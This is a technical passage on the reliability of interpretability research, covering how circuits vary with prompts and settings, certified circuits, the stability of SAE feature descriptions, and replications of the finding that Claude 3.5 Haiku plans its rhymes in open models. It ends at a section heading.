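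Exact scores are slow to compute because each edge needs its own patched run, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Many researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts.

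Méloux and colleagues computed exact and EAP scores in GPT-2 small, on the IOI task and the greater-than task with years. The standard deviation of an edge's exact scores across prompts was often close to half their mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation in the example above were 1.5 instead of 0.5, B would score higher than A in 46% of datasets of 100 prompts.

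### The bootstrap and the Jaccard index

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a new sample of prompts, without collecting one. The researcher draws 100 prompts at random from a dataset of 100, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some prompts appear more than once, and about 37 don't appear at all. The researcher runs the whole discovery method on this new dataset, then repeats both steps many times and compares the circuits.

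The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two 20-edge circuits share 12 edges, the index is 12/(20 + 20 − 12) = 0.43, even though each shares 60% of its edges with the other. If they share 18, it is 18/22 = 0.82. Discovering one circuit on each of 100 resampled datasets gives 4,950 pairs of circuits, and researchers usually report the average index across them.

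### How much the circuits changed

Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, which requires choosing a singular or plural verb. For the bootstrap, they resampled each dataset 100 times. They also tried new datasets from the same general source and paraphrased the prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

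| How the dataset changed | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

These averages don't all cover the same experiments, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. On the five combinations of model and task that all three rows include, the mean overlaps were about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap between resampling and paraphrasing is larger than in the table.

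Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. But the bootstrap is supposed to imitate new datasets of the same size, so their rows should be similar. On the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B, the mean circuit error was also 66% with the bootstrap but only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the experiments may also have differed in another way, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits. The comparison between rows is therefore weaker evidence than the bootstrap results.

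The circuits also varied with the method's settings. For each model and task, Méloux and colleagues compared up to eight versions of the method, which differed in how they scored edges, averaged the scores or chose replacement values. They measured each circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit. The table shows some of the lowest overlaps and the number of shared edges, calculated from the overlap and the circuit sizes.

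| Model and task | Edges in the two circuits | Shared edges | Overlap | Circuit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 9 and 6 | 1 | 0.071 | 69% and 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 10 and 28 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% and 19% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 5 and 20 | 1 | 0.042 | 10% and 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 448 and 7 | 7 | 0.016 | 59% and 65% |

The overlap of 0.071 is weak evidence of instability. Both circuits give a different answer from the model's on most prompts, so neither explains the model's behaviour well, and one more shared edge would have doubled the overlap. The overlap of 0.016 is also misleading, because the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one. The results for greater-than and for GPT-2 small are more convincing because those circuits reproduce the model's answers fairly well and about equally often, but share few edges.

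The bootstrap results also need to be read alongside circuit error. Both Llama models had circuit errors of 66% to 80% on IOI and subject–verb agreement, so instability there may only mean that the method failed to find a good circuit. On greater-than, their error was about 21% and their mean overlaps were still only 0.42 and 0.33, which is better evidence that reasonable circuits vary. High overlap can also be uninformative, as with GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the overlap was 1.00 but the circuit had only one edge.

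When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, the circuit they found also changed with the strength of the noise. They tried amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at about 0.2.

Even so, the method kept selecting from the same small set of edges. Across 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small, found with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common edge, from MLP layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Average overlap hides such a stable core because it counts every edge equally.

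### A steadier way to score edges

Some of the variation comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) replaced EAP-IG's score with one based on conductance and called the result CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, whereas CEAP multiplies the change in each small step by the gradient in that step, then adds the products.

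An example adapted from their proof shows why this matters. Suppose the prompt moves from corrupted to clean in three steps, and edges A and B contribute separately to the output:

| | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Step 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

A's true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, which is what CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies A's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. Both methods correctly give B a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although patching B would change the output more.

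Wu and colleagues compared the methods on the same three tasks, using two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each sentence template, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and ran discovery on each sample. In every comparison, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful overall, so CEAP's advantage is mainly stability, and it did not gain that stability by choosing irrelevant edges.

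### Why the evidence on paraphrasing conflicts

Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts and compared them. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Templates also affected the circuits for IOI and greater-than, though the greater-than circuits changed gradually from one template to another. Models trained to have mostly zero weights still used different circuits for different templates.

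This seems to contradict the overlap of about 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. The most likely explanation is that they averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting edges. Suppose template A depends on edges 1 to 10 and template B on edges 11 to 20. Circuits for single prompts from A and B would have an overlap of 0. But if every dataset contained both templates in equal numbers, every averaged circuit could contain all 20 edges, giving an overlap of 1.

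The two studies also changed the wording in different ways. Two of the subject–verb prompts that Wu and colleagues compared pose different grammatical problems. In the prompt that begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to match the subject of an earlier verb. In the one that begins "The teachers the parent", it has to match the nearer of two nouns. Méloux and colleagues had no paraphrases for this task. Running CEAP and EAP-IG on the same templates, both one prompt at a time and averaged, would show how much each difference matters.

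Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. Low overlap between circuits doesn't establish this alone, since different edges might perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens in five Pythia models, using tokens grouped by how often they appeared in the training data. Circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but each worked on the others' tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

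Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same tests on small transformers trained to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. The tests found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. They would also have had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, on a circuit's own tokens.

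Researchers can run each circuit on the other's prompts to tell whether the circuits are interchangeable or implement different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues give an example in which one circuit failed to transfer. The circuits for the "senators" and "teachers" prompts had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. On the "teachers" prompt, the full model preferred one verb form by 0.120 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit preferred it by 0.072, but the "senators" circuit preferred the opposite form by 0.224. The "teachers" circuit transferred much better to the "senators" prompt, where it preferred the same form as the full model by 0.257, compared with the model's 0.353. This example shows that low overlap sometimes reflects a difference in what the circuits do, though one pair of prompts can't show how often circuits fail to transfer.

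### When a bad score comes from a small denominator

Wu and colleagues found that many extreme faithfulness scores, like those Miller and colleagues saw on some prompts, come from dividing by a number close to zero. An extreme score therefore doesn't always mean that a circuit has failed badly.

They define unfaithfulness as |1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|, where each effect is the change in output between the corrupted and clean prompts. A perfect score is 0. Suppose a circuit falls short of the model by 0.02 on two prompts:

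| | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.001 | −0.019 | 0.02 | 20 |

The average unfaithfulness is about 10, although the circuit is equally close to the model on both prompts. Summing the effects before dividing gives 0.361/0.401 = 0.90, or an unfaithfulness of 0.10.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, one subject–verb prompt had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit, but an unfaithfulness of about 80 with some larger circuits. Prompts where the model's effect was close to zero tended to have the worst scores, even though the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on them. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects across prompts before dividing, which gives less weight to prompts where the model barely responds. Errors in opposite directions can then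 cancel out, so researchers should also report the average size of the gap.

### Keeping only the edges that recur

A researcher who expects circuits to vary can run the search many times and keep the edges that recur. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, did this with different pruning thresholds, which determine how many nodes and edges stay in the circuit. Parekh sorted the edges into three groups:

- Core edges appear under every setting.
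- Contingent edges appear under at least half of the settings, but not all.
- Noise edges appear under fewer than half.

Across nine settings, the mean overlap between circuits was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. The core was about one-fortieth the size of the set of edges that appeared under any setting. Patching the core's nodes produced 57% of the effect of patching every node that appeared under any setting, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes.

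The settings have to differ in more than strictness. If each stricter setting only removes edges from the previous circuit, the core is the smallest circuit, and comparing settings adds nothing. Parekh avoided this by combining strict thresholds for nodes with loose ones for edges, and the reverse. Edges with high scores are also more likely to pass any threshold, so a high frequency partly reflects a high score and doesn't show that the edge would be found again with a new set of prompts.

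*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about changes to the dataset. Its method deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs discovery on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the method requires 90% agreement, it would include an edge that appeared in 980 runs and exclude one that appeared in 20. It would abstain on an edge that appeared in 600 runs and leave it out of the circuit, whereas a simple majority vote would keep it.

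If *p* is the probability of deleting an example and τ is the required agreement, each decision to include or exclude an edge stays the same after any *r* changes to the dataset, where

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.90. This gives log 0.6 / log 0.95 = 9.96, so the guarantee covers up to nine changes, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the 1,000 runs only estimate how often each edge would appear.

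The certified IOI circuit and the best EAP-IG circuit both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuit used 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30%. For greater-than, it needed 1% instead of 4%. On image classifiers, certified circuits also beat a majority vote over the same number of runs, so their advantage came from more than averaging. The extra runs can add little time. By saving the scores for each image, Anani and colleagues completed 1,000 runs on an image classifier in about 2.4 times the time of one.

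The largest guarantees deserve caution. For greater-than, Anani and colleagues deleted each prompt with 99% probability and certified a circuit against 50 changes. But the dataset had only 100 prompts, so each run used one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs should have had none. The guarantee depends on how the code handles an empty dataset, because unless runs without prompts also selected edges, no edge could have appeared in the required 90% of runs. The IOI result is safer because each run used about five prompts on average and almost no runs were empty.

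Certification also can't show that a circuit is correct, because a method that always chose the same irrelevant edges would be perfectly stable. Certified circuits identified 95% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 78% for the full model. This doesn't show that the circuits are correct either, because Anani and colleagues tested each one only on photographs of its own class, and a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

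### Descriptions of features vary too

Some circuits consist of SAE features, which researchers often label with descriptions that language models write and score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how stable these scores are for about 250 features each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

They changed one part of the process at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 usually count as poor. The table shows the results for detection, in which a model uses the description to pick out texts that activate the feature.

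| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of example texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested. Another score, fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the marked words in a text match the description, stayed below 0.35 under every change. A low value isn't always a fault, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. But such differences don't explain why a new random draw from the same texts changed the scores so much.

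For every score, these choices together caused more variation than the SAE's design did. When the score was based on how well a model predicted the feature's activity word by word, the random draw alone caused 59% of the variation in Pythia-160M, compared with less than 7% for the SAE's design. If a paper finds one SAE design more interpretable than another, the difference may therefore come from the random draw. Average scores can hide this problem because they often stay steady while the ranking of individual features changes. For some scores, the top ten features from two different draws overlapped no more than expected by chance.

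van der Ben and colleagues kept the scoring model and the layer fixed, so they may have missed other sources of variation. They recommend repeating the analysis with several random draws and reporting the intraclass correlation. They also recommend dividing the overlap between top-ranked features by the overlap expected by chance. If two top-ten lists from 250 features share four features, their overlap is 4/16 = 0.25, about 12 times the chance level of 0.02.

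### Is 0.8 a good threshold?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of the eight combinations in their own bootstrap results met that standard, and its circuit had just one edge.

A fixed cut-off for overlap is too lenient for large circuits and too strict for small ones. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.82, so they would pass. Two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would almost never share an edge, so an overlap of 0.43 between circuits of that size is far above chance, but it fails the test. Dividing the overlap by the chance level helps with large circuits, but it makes almost any overlap between small circuits look impressive. Researchers should therefore report both the overlap and the chance level.

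The threshold also treats all edges as equally important. A circuit can fail because its weakest edges keep changing while its core stays the same, or because the search returns different circuits that do the same job. Adding prompts may also be enough to make a circuit pass, since averages over larger samples vary less. This improves the estimate but doesn't make the edges a better explanation. Failing the 0.8 threshold is therefore a useful warning that a circuit needs further checks, but the threshold can't determine whether to believe the circuit.

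### What to report

1. Fix the number of edges before comparing circuits, and report the circuit's error on held-out prompts. If the error is high, improve the circuit before studying its stability.
2. Resample the prompts at least 100 times and repeat the selection of edges each time. With EAP, researchers can save every prompt's scores and resample those, so they only have to run the model again to measure each circuit's error.
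3. Report the mean overlap, its spread and the level expected by chance, along with the mean and spread of the circuit error.
4. List how often each edge appears, and test the edges that appear in most runs as a circuit of their own.
5. Find a circuit for each template separately before averaging over templates.
6. Change the scoring method, the averaging rule and the corruption one at a time, and report every result.
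7. Where overlap is low, run each circuit on the other's prompts. Keep only the selected edges when doing this. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

For a 20-edge circuit in GPT-2 small, a report might contain these hypothetical results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Error on held-out prompts | 11% on average, and 8% to 15% in the middle 90% of resamples |
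| Overlap across 100 resamples | 0.62 on average, with a chance level below 0.001 |
| Edges in at least 90% of resamples | 13, with an error of 14% when run alone |
| Overlap between two templates | 0.15 |
| Error after swapping those templates' circuits | 60%, up from 12% |

This circuit falls short of 0.8, but most of its edges recur, and those edges alone perform nearly as well as the full circuit. The difference between templates is a bigger problem, because their circuits have little in common and fail on each other's prompts. The researcher should therefore describe a separate circuit for each template instead of claiming one for the whole task.

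## Testing whether a finding holds on new prompts and new models

Most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy of GPT-2 small trained from a different random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. Circuits can also differ between sentence templates within one model, so a finding may fail on new prompts even in the model where it was found.

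### What can carry over

Trott lists five ways in which a component of one model can correspond to a component of another. The examples here use induction heads.

| Kind of correspondence | Example of a claim about two models |
|---|---|
| Function | Both have heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help copy what followed it |
| Position | The heads are at a similar relative depth |
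| Relations | The heads read from previous token heads in an earlier layer |
| Development | The heads form after a similar amount of training |
| Configuration | The heads' weights have a similar geometric arrangement |

Trott regards function as the only strict requirement for saying that two components do the same thing. The other criteria add confidence and help describe how the models differ.

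Trott tested position and development on heads that attend to the previous token, using 36 Pythia models (nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters). At 16 points in each model's training, Trott measured how much attention every head gave to the previous token in ten stories.

The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. One curve, based only on the training step, explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and their scores peaked higher. The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and there was little agreement in relative depth across model sizes.

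The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because any curves that start low and rise once will resemble each other. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not ablate them, so the experiment doesn't test what the heads do. It also covers an easy case, a simple kind of head in models from one family trained on the same data. Even in this case, a claim about which layer holds the head would often have failed.

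### Neurons and steering vectors on new text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) kept the model the same and compared which sentences from different datasets most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking documents or cards out of pockets and bags. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

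Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but also in 82% of the sets furthest along a random direction. They both found one in 14% of the sets drawn at random. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, and these groups of sentences differ from one dataset to the next.

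Some meaning carried over. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activity in 27% of the word–neuron pairs tested. The trend went in the same direction in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages for 5.9% of pairs, about twice as many as expected by chance.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons in models newer than BERT should avoid the illusion. The paper used text from many sources to study neurons that promote one particular next token, but it acknowledges that the illusion could return for a neuron that is most active in only one kind of text. The problem also affects newer tools. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for descriptions of SAE features changed considerably with the source of the text.

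*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) found that steering vectors often worked on changed prompts, but that for several concepts a reasonable rewording made them fail. The vectors were also unreliable on the kind of prompt they came from, where irrelevant biases could strongly affect how well a vector worked on each input.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that two properties of the training activations help predict whether steering succeeds. One is how well the activations for the two opposing behaviours separate, and the other is directional agreement. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired contrasting examples, and directional agreement is the mean cosine similarity between the individual differences and this average.

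Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. The second average matches neither difference well, so there is less reason to expect it to work on a third pair. Researchers can calculate these similarities before they run any steering experiments.

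### Circuits across training, scale and tasks

The IOI circuit has held up better than neuron 221. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Individual components of the IOI circuit changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Circuits in larger models needed more components, and the set of components was more stable once the model had learned the task, though it sometimes changed substantially even late in training.

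"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" concludes that circuits from small, fully trained models can be informative about larger ones. This supports applying a claim about function to a larger model, such as "some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one", but not a list of specific heads. The Pythia models it studied share their architecture and training data, so the result is weaker evidence about other model families.

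Components can also carry over between tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. The circuits shared about 78% of their heads, and interventions indicated that the model used largely the same process for both tasks.

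Two tasks can use the same heads without sharing all of their computation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic prompts also had an effect when the prompts were in ordinary language. But both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might only have helped produce the answer. The same doubt applies to the name and colour tasks, since both end with copying a word from the prompt. The paper also cites a 2024 test in which Nainani and colleagues varied the IOI prompts and found that the model reused the circuit but added input connections. The paper concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor failure in a new setting.

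### A claim about how Claude writes rhymes

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised this rhyme by choosing the last word only when it reached the end of the line, or planned it by choosing "rabbit" before starting the line and then writing towards it.

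Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a trained model that replaces the MLP layers with sparse features, each of which can affect several later layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token between the two lines. They suppressed these features and added one for "green", at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In another test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

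Haiku and its CLT are both private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested how far the result extends to open models, in a study first submitted to a workshop's track on reproducibility. Jacopin split it into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the newline, well before the rhyme word.
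3. Features for the planned word are active at the newline before the model writes the line.

Only the second and third claims are evidence of planning. The first can also be true of a model that improvises, because an intervention just before the rhyme word could change that word directly.

Jacopin also listed the differences from the original experiment:

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
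| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B |
| Transcoder | A private CLT with 30 million features | Six open CLTs, the largest with 2.5 million features |
| Finding features | Trace back from the word the model wrote | Search for features that promote rhyming words |
| Strength of intervention | Not reported | Eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100 |
| Prompt | The model still has the line to write | Mostly prompts that stop just before the rhyme word, with a separate test on whole lines |
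| Poems | One for the position test, 25 for adding words | One to four for most tests |

How features were found matters most when interpreting a null result. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "rabbit", so they could find a feature that acted early and through several intermediate steps. Jacopin had no tool to do this with the open CLTs, and instead checked which words each feature promotes directly. A feature found this way may be good at producing a word immediately but play no part in planning it. If it has no effect at the newline, the model could still be planning there using other features.

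### What carried over to small models

Jacopin combined the models and CLTs into seven set-ups and tried intervening at every position and strength in each. The first claim held in all seven. In six set-ups, the intervention changed the rhyme only at the prompt's last token, right before the rhyme word. In the seventh, the only effective position was one token earlier. Intervening at the newline did not affect the rhyme.

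The added word's probability rose from almost zero to 48% in the Gemma set-up and to 85% in the Llama set-up, which is enough to change the generated text. It reached 0.9% in one Qwen3 set-up and stayed below 0.0005% in the other four, although it rose 157-fold in one of them. Jacopin therefore recommends reporting the baseline and the absolute probability as well as any ratio.

A control with random features weakens even the first claim. Of 30 random features, 25 also had their strongest effect on the last token. Almost any intervention has the most influence there, so the location is weak evidence of when the model chooses its rhyme. The rhyme features differed only in the size of their effect, since no random feature raised the probability of its own preferred word above 0.3%.

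Prompts that stop just before the rhyme word leave the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore also ended the prompts at the newline, intervened there, and let the models write the whole line, producing 8,640 lines. In Gemma, the added word "around" became the first word of 703 of 720 lines. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, Gemma wrote "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the original poem's rhyme.

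The score that Jacopin had chosen in advance almost led to the opposite conclusion. It counted lines that ended with a rhyme for "around", which rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 (p = 0.03). But it also counted lines that began with "around" and repeated it at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines where "around" appeared before the last word, the count instead fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin did this recount after seeing the data, so it is exploratory, but a score that the inserted word can satisfy by itself is a poor test of planning.

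For the third claim, Jacopin measured the share of active features that promoted the upcoming rhyme. In Gemma, the share was 0% at newlines and 0.28% mid-line. In Llama, it was 1.02% at newlines and 2.06% mid-line. Jacopin writes that the newline share never exceeded the mid-line share. In the published figures, the newline share is higher in three Qwen3 set-ups, but by less than 0.07 percentage points and based on one prompt each.

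The earlier tests all rely on CLT features, so the final one used ordinary activation patching. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin then copied the whole residual stream at the newline, in every layer, from one poem into the other and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching (p = 0.12).

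### How small an effect the test could detect

Jacopin reports that the patching test could detect a rate as low as 1.4%, where an effect counts as detected if the 95% confidence intervals with and without patching don't overlap. Without patching, the interval for 4 lines out of 1,260 extends up to about 0.8%. With patching, the interval starts above 0.8% only if at least 18 of the 1,260 lines (1.4%) take the other rhyme.

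Gemma followed the poem's own rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 unpatched lines, or 28%. If patching had transferred a plan completely, the other rhyme might have appeared at about that rate, which is 20 times the lowest rate the test could detect. The test could therefore have detected a small fraction of the effect the planning hypothesis predicts.

The 1.4% is optimistic. It is the smallest *observed* rate that would count, so if the true rate were 1.4%, the experiment would fall short of the required 18 lines nearly half the time. The true rate would have to be about 1.7% to give an 80% chance of reaching 18. The calculation also treats the lines as independent, although they come from only seven pairings of poems. If some poems respond more than others, the uncertainty about new poems is larger than the calculation suggests.

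The patch also left the original rhyme word in place at the end of the third line, where the model could still use it. The result shows that patching the newline isn't enough to change the rhyme in this model. The newline may still carry information about the rhyme, since the activations there differed between the paired poems.

Jacopin calls the overall result a boundary condition (a limit on where the claim holds), not a refutation. None of the tests used Haiku, which Jacopin estimates is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models tested, so they don't contradict the claim about Haiku. The small models may improvise where a larger one plans. They could also plan in a form that the CLT features don't capture, though the patching test makes this less likely for Gemma 2 2B. An earlier study, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), gave the instruction-tuned version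 of Gemma 2 2B the line about the carrot. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the study found no sign that it had planned the rhyme.

The results count against the broader claim that language models in general plan rhymes at the newline. Experiments on larger models help show which models do.

### Planning in larger models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning).

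To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to represent "accountant" before it chooses between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" on more than 80% of the prompts that needed it. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Both changes had the same effects in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so models that couldn't yet do the task reliably already had part of the mechanism.

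Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and amplified those for another rhyme. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the new second lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and new second lines and had the steered model finish them, it produced the new rhyme about as often for the original lines as for the new ones. They conclude that these models plan forward but do little backward planning for couplets.

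Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about backward planning from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and asked the model to complete it. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt, where it favoured the original rhyme and may have hidden a small effect of this kind. The two studies disagree partly because they measured backward planning differently.

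They also don't settle whether planning happens at the newline. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all 23 models by steering at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used patching to test the position in 14 models. They used five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, patched every layer at one token, and generated 100 lines per model. The table shows how often the new line rhymed with the other prompt's first line.

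| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the newline. But probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of every family, so the information was present even where patching it had almost no effect.

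Size alone can't explain this pattern, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. A simple size threshold within the Gemma family doesn't fit either, since Maar and colleagues found an effect in Gemma 2 9B, while Ma and Rui found none in Gemma-3-12B. Differences in architecture or training probably matter too. The positive result in Gemma-3-27B also makes Jacopin's null result more informative, because it shows that patching the newline can reveal a plan when a model uses one there.

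### Designing a replication

These studies suggest a procedure for testing a finding on new prompts or models.

1. Split the claim into parts that can fail separately, and decide in advance what each result would mean. "The model plans its rhymes" combines claims about the behaviour, a position and the features that are active there. Jacopin's first claim held everywhere, but without the others it was not evidence of planning.

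2. List every departure from the original, including ones that look like technical details. Jacopin describes one test as an exact repeat of Maar and colleagues' steering method, but used a fixed layer and measured how often lines rhymed at all. Maar and colleagues describe searching for the best layer and measuring how often a chosen rhyme appeared. Even an identical setting can have different effects. The steering vector had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 gave interventions of very different sizes.

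3. Vary whatever the original left open. The best strength in Jacopin's set-ups ranged from 1 to 25. In one Qwen3 set-up, choosing a different feature to add changed the largest increase in probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. A replication that tries one feature at one strength could easily miss an effect.

4. Include a positive control, which for rhymes could be Gemma-3-27B.

5. Before the experiment, calculate the smallest effect it could detect, and compare that with the original effect. Count prompts, not generated lines, as the independent units. For the best single layer in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that patching the newline changed the rhyme in 63% of lines. Treating the 100 lines as independent would give a confidence interval of about 53% to 72%. Ma and Rui resampled the five prompt pairs instead and got 48% to 78%. Adding pairs would narrow that interval, while generating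 more lines from the same five would help much less.

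## Reporting, reviewing and repeating published experiments

Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they intervened in the rhyme-planning experiment, so Jacopin had to try a range of strengths. Reporting that one number would have given Jacopin a starting point and made the null results easier to interpret.

### What a report needs to contain

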